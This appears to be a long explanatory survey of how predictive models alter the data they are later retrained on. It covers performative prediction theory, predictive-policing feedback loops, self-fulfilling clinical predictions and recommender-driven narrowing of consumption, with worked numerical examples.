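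Retraining relies on people responding smoothly to predictions, but institutions often act on cutoffs. A school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the student. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts are possible even with such cutoffs, and that a forecaster can find them efficiently.

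Accuracy in this theorem means calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events given a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent happen. The theorem covers a stronger version, multicalibration, which also requires forecasts to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups. It assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that forecasts affect outcomes but not inputs. The forecaster can also choose between forecasts at random, which handles cases where no single forecast would come true.

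The method comes from a game in which a forecaster repeatedly announces a probability and an opponent, having seen it, chooses the outcome. Existing algorithms keep the forecaster's average error close to zero in every group, whatever the opponent does. People who react to a forecast cannot be harder to handle than an opponent who is free to choose any outcome. Perdomo therefore runs such an algorithm for n rounds on people's real responses, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one at random for every new case. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds cut it in half. The rate is the same for forecasting without feedback.

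This answers Morgenstern's doubt more fully than the 1954 proof, which required continuity and gave no procedure. But Perdomo also shows that the resulting forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose an event's true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast whenever the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point lower otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example. If the forecaster always said 0 percent, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and the error would be 0.01.

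Forecasting 100 percent would give the same squared error, since the event would then happen 99 percent of the time, so squared error is no basis for choosing between the two forecasts. If the event is a student dropping out of school, that choice determines whether nearly all students stay or nearly all leave. Perdomo suggests that part of the answer is to reconsider what predictions are for and build those goals into the loss.

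### What fails without the assumptions

The retraining theorem needs each of its conditions, and Perdomo and colleagues show what can happen when one is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because each forecast produces the outcome that the next one predicts. No forecast is stable, although a forecast of one half is optimal.

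Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even though strong convexity mostly just makes training faster in ordinary machine learning. Suppose the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is the outcome times the parameter. If the outcome is even slightly positive, retraining minimizes the loss by setting the parameter to −1. The next outcome is then negative, so the next round of retraining sets the parameter to 1, and the cycle repeats. This happens for any positive ε, however small.

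Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary, meaning that no weaker version would guarantee convergence in every case. A particular system can violate them and still converge. For example, if a forecast changes only how widely outcomes spread around a fixed mean, ε may be far above the limit, but retraining with a squared loss finds the mean in one round.

Neural networks almost always violate the convexity condition, because their loss has many local minima as a function of the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. People react to what a model predicts, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions should have the same effect. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions,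 as squared error is, and retraining converges to a stable classifier or close to one.

The trade-off is a stricter limit on how the data may change. The distributions produced by different models must all cover the same cases, so no model may make a type of case disappear. The imaginary lender whose applicants all switched to Oxford shoes would violate this condition, because its model removed sneakers from the data. The condition is more plausible when rejected applicants change some of their details at random, as in the simulations by Mofakhami and colleagues.

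### When people adapt slowly

The basic theory assumes that people have finished reacting to a model before anyone collects the next batch of data. Traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation app, but loan applicants can take years to learn what a new model rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension with memory, in which a transition map gives the next distribution as a function of the deployed model and the current distribution. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the distribution stays the same while the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that distribution. Long-term performative risk is the model's loss once people have stopped adapting.

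When users adapt slowly, a better model can look worse at first. Suppose in each round the users of the running app move only halfway from their current mean and variance to the values in the table. If the app changes its forecast from 2 to 2.2, the risk rises from 0.400 to 0.406 in the first round, because the forecast has changed by more than the users have. The risk is just above 0.400 in the second round and falls to 0.398 in the third, when the new forecast first beats the old one. A company that tested the change for one round would reject it. For the same reason, a change could look good in a short test but harm people later.

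### Learning from limited data

Retraining that converges in theory may not converge with real samples. Kabra and Patel prove that if engineers collect the same number of cases in each round, the model never settles at the stable point. Chance errors in one sample change the next model, which changes the data for the model after that. In the running example, with a constant variance, this feedback makes the long-run variance of the forecast a third larger than sampling error alone would. If the mean moved by 0.9 for each unit of θ instead of 0.5, the variance would be more than five times as large. Collecting more cases in each successive round removes the problem, as do penalties that make the updates increasingly cautious.

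*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) shows when data collected before deployment are enough to estimate a model's performative risk, meaning its expected error once people respond to its predictions. If the form of the response is known, and each prediction changes the probability of the outcome by a linear formula, developers can correct the old data for the response. Any class of models that is learnable without feedback then remains learnable with it. If the response could take any form, no amount of old data is enough to estimate the risk.

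In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) assume less about how people respond to predictions and ask how wrong a model could be in the worst case. They consider a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before launching it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the trial follow the app and make its predictions come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The trial would then make the app look more accurate than it would be across the whole Bay Area.

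Rodemann and colleagues' bounds on this error grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. A larger sample does not make up for this, since the bounds shrink to zero only if that share does. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The altered data still help estimate how strongly the rest of the population will react, which can tighten the guarantee for the original model.

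They illustrate the bounds with German employment records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, a model retrained on these data to predict who will stay unemployed would have a loss at most 0.3 nats higher on the whole population than in training. Sampling contributes 0.01 nats and the changes contribute 0.29. This guarantee is weak, since a forecaster who gives every case a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 nats. The example is also only an illustration, because the records don't show whether any prediction caused the changes.

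Studies in this field often lack data on how real people respond to a model. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested retraining on a real credit dataset but simulated how applicants would alter their details to get a loan. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of models. Without one, nobody can say how often real systems meet the condition for convergence, or how far their stable models are from the best ones.

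### Measuring the power to steer

It is easier to measure how far a firm could move people if it chose to than to measure their full response. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest distance, averaged over people, that it could move their data by changing its algorithm. This bounds what the firm can gain from steering people, and a firm with no performative power can improve its predictions only by learning.

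Since the definition takes the largest effect over all possible changes, measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound. *Performative Power* uses a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display. Advertisements in the second position received 0.0233 clicks per display, so this was an increase of 21 percent.

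Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran a randomized experiment on online search with a browser extension that rearranged people's results. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that consistently ranking a result lower distorted the traffic at the first position by as much as 66 percent. They use this figure to estimate Google's power over a competing website that depends on search traffic. They assume that 80 percent of the site's search referrals come from Google and that the site is among the top two results for 70 percent of those. They also reduce the effect by a fifth to allow for a smaller distortion at the second position. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30 percent of the site's incoming traffic.

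Only the 66 percent comes from the experiment. The 80 percent is close to a figure from the European Commission's case against Google, which was up to 82 percent for price comparison sites in Europe in 2012. The other inputs are assumptions. Using the largest measured effect is reasonable because performative power concerns what a firm could do. For the same reason, the estimate is not evidence that Google has diverted this much traffic from anyone.

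Power also depends on the alternatives people have, as Morgenstern had already noticed when comparing a single forecaster with several rivals. In a simple market model, *Performative Power* finds that a monopolist has the most power and that personalized predictions increase it. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users would switch firms rather than accept any burden from adapting. Few real platforms are interchangeable, since people who switch may lose their contacts or history.

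## How a model's decisions select and alter its future data

The retraining theory in the previous section assumes that engineers can observe the outcome of every case after they deploy a model. But an organization that acts on a model's predictions often learns the outcomes of only some cases, and the predictions help determine which. Police discover crimes where they patrol, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Hospitals usually record a patient's outcome, but the treatment that followed a prediction may have changed that outcome.

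### Crime records depend on patrols

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. Each recorded crime raises PredPol's forecast for the same area for a while. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to the city's records of drug crime. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods already accounted for most recorded drug crimes, but estimates from health surveys and census data suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

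The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug crime was a useful test because health surveys provide an estimate of it that doesn't come from the police. The feedback doesn't depend on that estimate being right, because the algorithm recommended the targeted areas more strongly whenever simulated patrols found extra crime there.

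### The policing urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained this feedback with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
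2. The officer finds a crime there with a fixed probability, which is the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Nothing that happens in the other district that day is recorded. Suppose the true rates are equal and A has 70 percent of the balls. The officer then goes to A on 70 percent of days, and 70 percent of new records come from A. The new records match the old ones, so they give no reason to change the patrols, even though the patrols should be split evenly.

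The shares fluctuate randomly at first, but each new ball changes them less as the urn fills, and eventually they settle. Ensign and colleagues show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With ten of each, A has a 95 percent chance of ending up with between 29 and 71 percent. If past policing left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's final share will be 60 percent on average, so the new data do not correct the old imbalance.

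When the crime rates differ, the shares no longer settle at random. Suppose the rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B 52.4 percent of them. If patrols start evenly split, B supplies 52.4 percent of new records. But once B has 52.4 percent of the urn, it gets more patrols and supplies 54.8 percent of new records, which raises its share again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100 percent.

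This can take a very long time. If both districts start with the same large number of records, A's records would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B received 90 percent of the patrols. A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the process. Deleting old records also speeds it up, because new ones then keep their influence. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of removal each round and used figures from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100 percent.

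One remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover before the forecasting program uses them. The police keep each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose an officer patrols one of two districts each day, going to A 90 percent of the time and to B the rest, and the crime rate is 10 percent in both. In 100 days, the officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. The police keep a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, an average of 0.9 from each. The method is closely related to weighting records by their probability of observation. In simulations, it brought the urn model to the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around those shares. However, the police discard more than 80 percent of the discoveries in this example, and the method assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in either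 district.

### Crimes that the public reports

Police also learn about crimes when people report them, even in a district that nobody patrols. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn and concluded that they weaken the feedback but can't eliminate it. Their formula suggests that the weakening can be considerable. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and reports reflect the true crime rates, B's share in the example above settles at 53.6 percent instead of 100, only 1.2 points too high. If reports make up 5 percent of the weight, it settles at 71 percent. Public reports should therefore dampen the loop much more for crimes that people usually report, such as burglary, than for drug possession. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, however, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many reports in the data.

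Crime reports introduce a separate bias if some communities are less willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate. Patrols did not affect these data, so removing the feedback loop would not have fixed the bias.

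Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive methods with ordinary hotspot policing, in which police use simple statistics to find areas with a lot of past crime. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive methods were fairer and more accurate over the period, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse in the long run. In some of the simulations, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland, because the loop amplifies whatever differences the records contain, regardless of group.

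At least one randomized trial has involved real police. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared days when an algorithm chose where to patrol with days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues report that the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. This is evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but both may have relied on similar records. The trial also didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated after long use, the effect predicted by the urn model.

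### Loans that a bank never makes

Ensign and colleagues list lending, hiring and college admissions among the areas with the same problem, because decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept. Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 percent, and its model predicts 15 percent for a group of applicants whose true risk is 5 percent. The bank rejects them all, so it gets no repayment records from them, and the estimate stays at 15 percent each time the bank retrains the model.

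The bank would discover and correct the opposite mistake. If the model predicted a 5 percent default risk for a group whose true risk was 15 percent, the bank would lend to them and soon see the defaults. Over time, the bank corrects its underestimates of risk, while its overestimates remain. The bank at least has a list of the people it refused, so it can tell which outcomes are missing, whereas in a police database a district without patrols can look the same as a district without crime.

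The loans the bank does make can also be misleading. A loan officer might approve some applicants with poor scores because of information the model doesn't use, such as a convincing business plan. These borrowers will probably repay more often than the people with the same scores who were refused. A model retrained only on approved loans would overestimate how often applicants with poor scores in general would repay.

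Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that lending can involve a second loop. When a high interest rate contributes to a default, as in the previous section's example, the bank does record the outcome, but its own decision helped cause it.

### Alerts that erase their own signal

Hospitals use predictions to prevent the outcomes they predict. Suppose a group of patients has a 30 percent risk of returning to hospital within a month of discharge. A model alerts staff whenever the predicted risk is at least 20 percent, and extra care after an alert halves the risk to 15 percent. If the hospital retrains the model each year on the latest records, the following happens:

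| Records used for training | Predicted risk | Alert? | Readmissions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before the alerts | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| From the year with alerts | 15% | No | 300 |
| From the year without alerts | 30% | Yes | 150 |

The second model correctly estimates these patients' risk at 15 percent, but their risk was that low only because they received extra care. Using the model removes the alert that led to this care, and another 150 patients per 1,000 return to hospital. Retraining never reaches a stable model, just as the forecast in the previous section kept alternating between 0 and 1.

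Keeping the old records doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital trains on all years together, with equal numbers of patients in each, the alert stays on through the first two rounds of retraining and turns off after the third. The estimate eventually hovers around 20 percent, and the alert is on in about two years out of three.

Clinicians deciding whether to give extra care need to know the risk without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define a baseline prediction as an estimate of what the outcome would be without the system. They show that recovering this baseline from post-deployment records requires further assumptions or a randomized experiment. Measuring the variables through which the system affects patients, such as the treatment they received, can help.

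### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of feedback in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of 130,000 intensive care patients in New York and Boston. They trained models to predict death or acute kidney injury and simulated what would happen if staff used them. When a simulated intervention succeeded, they applied what they call a label inversion, changing the recorded outcome (from death to survival, for example) but leaving the patient's other data as they were.

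In the first experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained a model that predicted death, each time setting its threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths. Even when only 5 percent of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.48, compared with 0.60 for models whose predictions had no effect.

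Prevented deaths may not account for all of this decline. The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. If about a tenth of patients die, these deaths add nearly as many label inversions as the prevented deaths do. They also occur among patients who look healthy, so the model has to flag many more people to catch 90 percent of deaths. Raising the share of successful warnings from 5 to 50 percent only reduced the average specificity from 0.48 to 0.41, which also suggests that something else contributed.

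A model can also affect the training data of other models. In the second experiment, a kidney injury model prevented some injuries and therefore some deaths. If half of its correct warnings were effective, 185 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the data for a new mortality model, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A third experiment used both models at once, so treatment based on one model's prediction could make the other's prediction out of date. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

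Vaid and colleagues tried removing from the data any patients whose care a prediction had changed, and separately tried adding a model input that identified them. Neither method fully restored performance. Both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction, and the researchers recommend that hospitals start doing this immediately.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

An alert that leads to better care tends to make its own prediction wrong. If doctors instead withhold treatment from patients because a model predicts they will die regardless, one who would have survived with treatment can die, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records.

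In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive care stays at the Boston hospital, in which about 10 percent of patients died. They set the model's threshold so that it initially predicted death for 20 percent of survivors. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted it, the simulation recorded a death. The researchers then retrained the model and repeated the process.

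As the updates continued, the model flagged more and more survivors while its AUROC stayed about the same. AUROC measures only how the model ranks patients, and that ranking barely changed even as predicted risks rose and more patients crossed the threshold. In another test, retraining improved a model over the years when there was no feedback loop, but with the loop, the retrained model did worse than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Relying mainly on the newest records was among the worst ways to update the model, although it is a sensible response to drift that the model doesn't cause.

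Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. If clinicians always trusted the model, its first round of false positives would raise the death rate from 10 to 28 percent, and a hospital would surely notice. The feedback loop was much weaker when clinicians trusted the model only part of the time. Excluding every patient the model had flagged from the new training data worked almost as well as an ideal method that removed only the false labels.

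Both this study and the one by Vaid and colleagues simulated changes to the outcomes in old records. Neither followed a model that a hospital had deployed and retrained, so their figures show what could happen under certain assumptions. The effects in hospitals may be much smaller. The decline of the Veterans Health Administration's algorithm, described earlier, was observed in real patients, but it can't be attributed to this kind of feedback.

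### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical cancer clinic to show that a self-fulfilling prediction can do harm without any retraining. The clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

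Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 percent of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive that long with radiotherapy and 25 percent without it. Under the new policy, overall survival falls from 50 to 42.5 percent. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the gap between the two groups has widened, so the policy would look like a success if it were judged by the model's accuracy.

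Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide range of models, including ones that were highly accurate before deployment. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the model distinguishes two groups and either everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. In numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

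Conversely, if a model directs an effective new treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility offers another way to interpret results such as the low AUROC that researchers in Michigan found for the Epic Sepsis Model. A low score may mean that a model predicts badly, or that doctors acted on its warnings and prevented some of the cases.

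Calibration has a similar problem. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, using it did not change patients' outcomes. Either their treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. Before anyone acted on its predictions, the readmission model was calibrated when it predicted a 30 percent risk. Once its alerts led to better care, only 15 percent of those patients returned, so the 30 percent prediction was too high.

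## How retraining on clicks narrows what a recommender shows

A recommender's records don't show whether a person would have clicked on an item it left out, just as a bank's records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Because the item gets no clicks, it looks unpopular when the model is retrained, which can narrow what the person is shown even if their tastes never change.

Training methods can make the problem worse. Clicks, plays and purchases record what people chose but not what they disliked. BPR, a standard method, therefore learns to rank the items a person has chosen above those they haven't. This treats a missing click as evidence of dislike, even though the person may never have seen many of the unchosen items.

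### Three rounds with two topics

Suppose a reader likes cooking and travel equally and clicks on 20 percent of the articles she sees about either. In each round, a news site publishes 100 articles on each topic and shows her 100 in total. In the first round, the site happens to show her 55 cooking articles and 45 travel articles, so she clicks on 11 about cooking and 9 about travel.

The recommender divides a reader's clicks on each topic by all 100 articles on that topic, so it counts articles she never saw as ones she ignored. It estimates her interest at 11 percent for cooking and 9 percent for travel. Because recommenders put the highest scores first, a small lead in score can produce a larger lead in exposure. We can model this by assuming that the site divides the next 100 places in proportion to the squares of the estimates.

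| Round | Cooking shown | Travel shown | Average clicks on cooking | Average clicks on travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

In the fourth round, cooking would get 83 places. The site's engagement would not drop, because she clicks on about 20 articles each round.

Dividing her clicks on each topic by the number of articles she saw on it would give 20 percent for both topics and restore an even split. This correction stops working once a topic disappears from her feed, because there are then no clicks or views to divide. The ranking rule also affects the split. If the site divided places in proportion to the estimates, the split would stay near 55 to 45 on average, much like the patrols in the policing urn.

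Popular items have a further advantage because they gather more data. An article with 2 clicks from 10 views has the same click rate as one with 2,000 clicks from 10,000 views, but the first article's rate could easily be luck. A system that penalizes uncertainty will show the second article and collect no more data on the first.

The loop can also make different people's feeds more alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a small film recommender that learns from reactions to its own suggestions. If two users like the dramas it shows them, it recommends more dramas to both and eventually predicts, wrongly, that they have the same tastes. A recommender that picks films at random avoids this error.

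### Three meanings of diversity

Studies of narrowing can measure the diversity of what one person consumes, the diversity of what everyone consumes combined, or the similarity between what different people consume. These measures can move in different directions.

A common measure of the first two is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. If wᵢ is the number of times someone consumed item i, d is the number of items and w̄ is the average of the wᵢ, then

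G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

If someone plays one song seven times and three others once each, their plays have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. For the collective version, wᵢ is the total for all users.

Shannon entropy runs the other way, with higher values for more diversity. If pᵢ is the share of consumption that goes to item i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The same listener has an entropy of 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four songs. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) uses entropy to measure how varied each listener's music is. In the cooking and travel example, the entropy of the reader's exposure falls from 0.99 bits in the first round to 0.89 in the third.

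The Jaccard index measures the similarity between two people. It is the number of items that both have consumed, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose ten people each buy a different book, and a recommender then leads all of them to buy the same bestseller as well. The entropy of each person's purchases rises from 0 to 1 bit. But the bestseller now accounts for half of all sales, the collective Gini coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.41, and the Jaccard index between any two people's purchases rises from 0 to a third. Researchers call this combination of more diverse individual consumption and less diverse collective consumption the diversity paradox.

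The Gini coefficient and entropy don't measure how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who alternates between two Beatles songs gets the same score as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

### Early simulations of the loop

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. They studied confounding, which arises because a click reflects both what a user likes and what the recommender showed them, and a system trained on clicks can't easily separate the two.

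At each step, every user chose one new item based on its appeal to them and its position in a ranked list. An item in tenth place had to be 6.3 times as appealing as the one in first place to be chosen. The researchers then compared each user's items with those of the most similar other user. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that would occur under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

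When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they were retrained at every step, the excess kept growing for all four ordinary types of recommender, but not for random recommendations. Users of the four ordinary types did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. Users who enjoyed their choices less also tended to have more excess overlap, which fits the idea that the feedback loop works badly for people with unusual tastes.

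This is good evidence that retraining alone can make behaviour more uniform, at least in a world where position matters so much. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while the others had only 10.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a different process in which the user's interest changes, so their results involve preference shift as well as exposure. They asked whether a person's interest in an item at time t, μₜ, can move arbitrarily far from its starting value if the system keeps showing the item. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting value exceeds any given limit at some point, even if it later comes back. It is strongly degenerate if that distance eventually stays above any given limit.

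Weak degeneracy essentially follows if an exposure always has a chance of raising interest that is above a certain level and of lowering interest that is below it. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, the size of each change is limited, and very high interest rises and very low interest falls by at least some fixed amount on average.

The weak condition is so easy to meet that it says little about real harm. Someone whose interest always tends to return to normal, but with normally distributed random fluctuations, would meet it, because a rare run of fluctuations will eventually pass any limit. The strong condition is more worrying, but it assumes that enthusiasm feeds on itself. In the simplest version of the model, interest changes by the rule

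μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where b is a constant. If k is 0.1, the distance from the balance point grows by a tenth with each exposure, without end. If k is −0.1, as it might be for someone who gradually tires of a favourite song, the distance shrinks by a tenth and interest settles. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody usually knows which rule real people follow.

In one simulation, recommenders chose five items at a time from 100 for a user with self-reinforcing interests. Every system except random selection soon concentrated on about five items. Because it was more accurate, a system that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard methods that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations also drove the user's interests to extremes, but much more slowly. With such a user, the only sure protection is to show each item a limited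 number of times, which requires a steady supply of new items.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from real records. It uses the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020, covering 1,448 items, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008, covering 9,254 artists. The Amazon items seem to be types of product, such as coffee, so a switch between brands would count as a repeat purchase.

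The simulation works as follows:

1. The first six months of real data are used to fit and test a recommender, and to set up a model of how people choose on their own.
2. On each simulated day, the people who were active in the real data make as many choices as they really did.
3. For each choice, a person follows the recommender with a fixed probability, η, called the adoption rate. The person then picks from a list of 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely. Otherwise the person chooses independently.
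4. At the end of each month, the recommender is retrained on the simulated choices and the model of independent choice is updated. This continues for 24 months.

The researchers compared eight algorithms at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The table shows how the results at the end of the run changed as adoption rose from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of one person's consumption | Small changes, with clear increases for some algorithms | Large increases for all algorithms |
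| Diversity across everyone | Generally lower | Little change overall |
| Similarity between users | More than doubled for three algorithms | Rose by at most 15 percent |

SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items, concentrated demand the most, raising the collective Gini coefficient on the Amazon data from 0.71 to 0.95. In a sample of products, coffee sold 36 percent more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86 percent less. ItemKNN, which recommends items that often occur alongside a person's earlier choices, sent more demand to niche products. The same loop can therefore have quite different effects depending on the algorithm and the market.

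### Why individuals look both more and less diverse

So far, this looks like the diversity paradox. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each adoption rate through time, the average individual Gini coefficient rose throughout the two years at every rate, which means that individual diversity fell. Invented figures show how both results can hold:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini at the end |
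|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

People who usually follow recommendations end up more diverse than people who never do (0.60 against 0.70), though both groups become less diverse over time.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. This goes too far, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. The recommender's effect is the difference in diversity between adoption rates at the same date, and by this measure it mostly made each person's consumption more diverse.

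Part of the decline over time may come from how it is measured. Suppose someone alternates between buying coffee and buying something new. After two purchases, the Gini coefficient is 0, because they have bought each item once. After 20 it is 0.41, and after 200 it is 0.49. The person's habits stay the same, but the coffee purchases accumulate. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate the coefficient from each person's consumption history, so longer histories could raise it in the same way.

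The simulation's assumptions about how people choose are another likely cause. When simulated people choose on their own, 40 percent of their options are items popular with everyone, 40 percent are their own past favourites and only 20 percent are items they have never tried. The formula for an item's appeal also adds a bonus for popularity. Because the simulation updates the options each month, a purchase can help an item return to the list and sell again, which creates a feedback loop even without a recommender.

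The same assumption affects the comparison between adoption rates. In the model, people who choose on their own pick from a list full of old favourites, so following a recommendation instead can easily make their consumption more even. If real people explore more on their own than the model assumes, recommendations would add less diversity and might reduce it.

### What the earlier study found

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had used the same model of choice four months earlier, with 2,191 Amazon customers and 1,561 product categories. It compared adoption rates mainly at the end of two simulated years and reported the paradox in its usual form. Full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the algorithm, while collective diversity fell for most algorithms. People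 who bought little were hardly affected.

One of its results shows a serious weakness in the individual measure. At full adoption, an algorithm called LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories to everyone. Similarity between users more than doubled, yet individual diversity appeared to rise by the 11 percent mentioned above. This is possible because the individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly a person's purchases are divided among the items they have bought, not how many different items they buy. Someone who buys the same 20 things equally often gets a perfect score of 0, however many other things are on sale.

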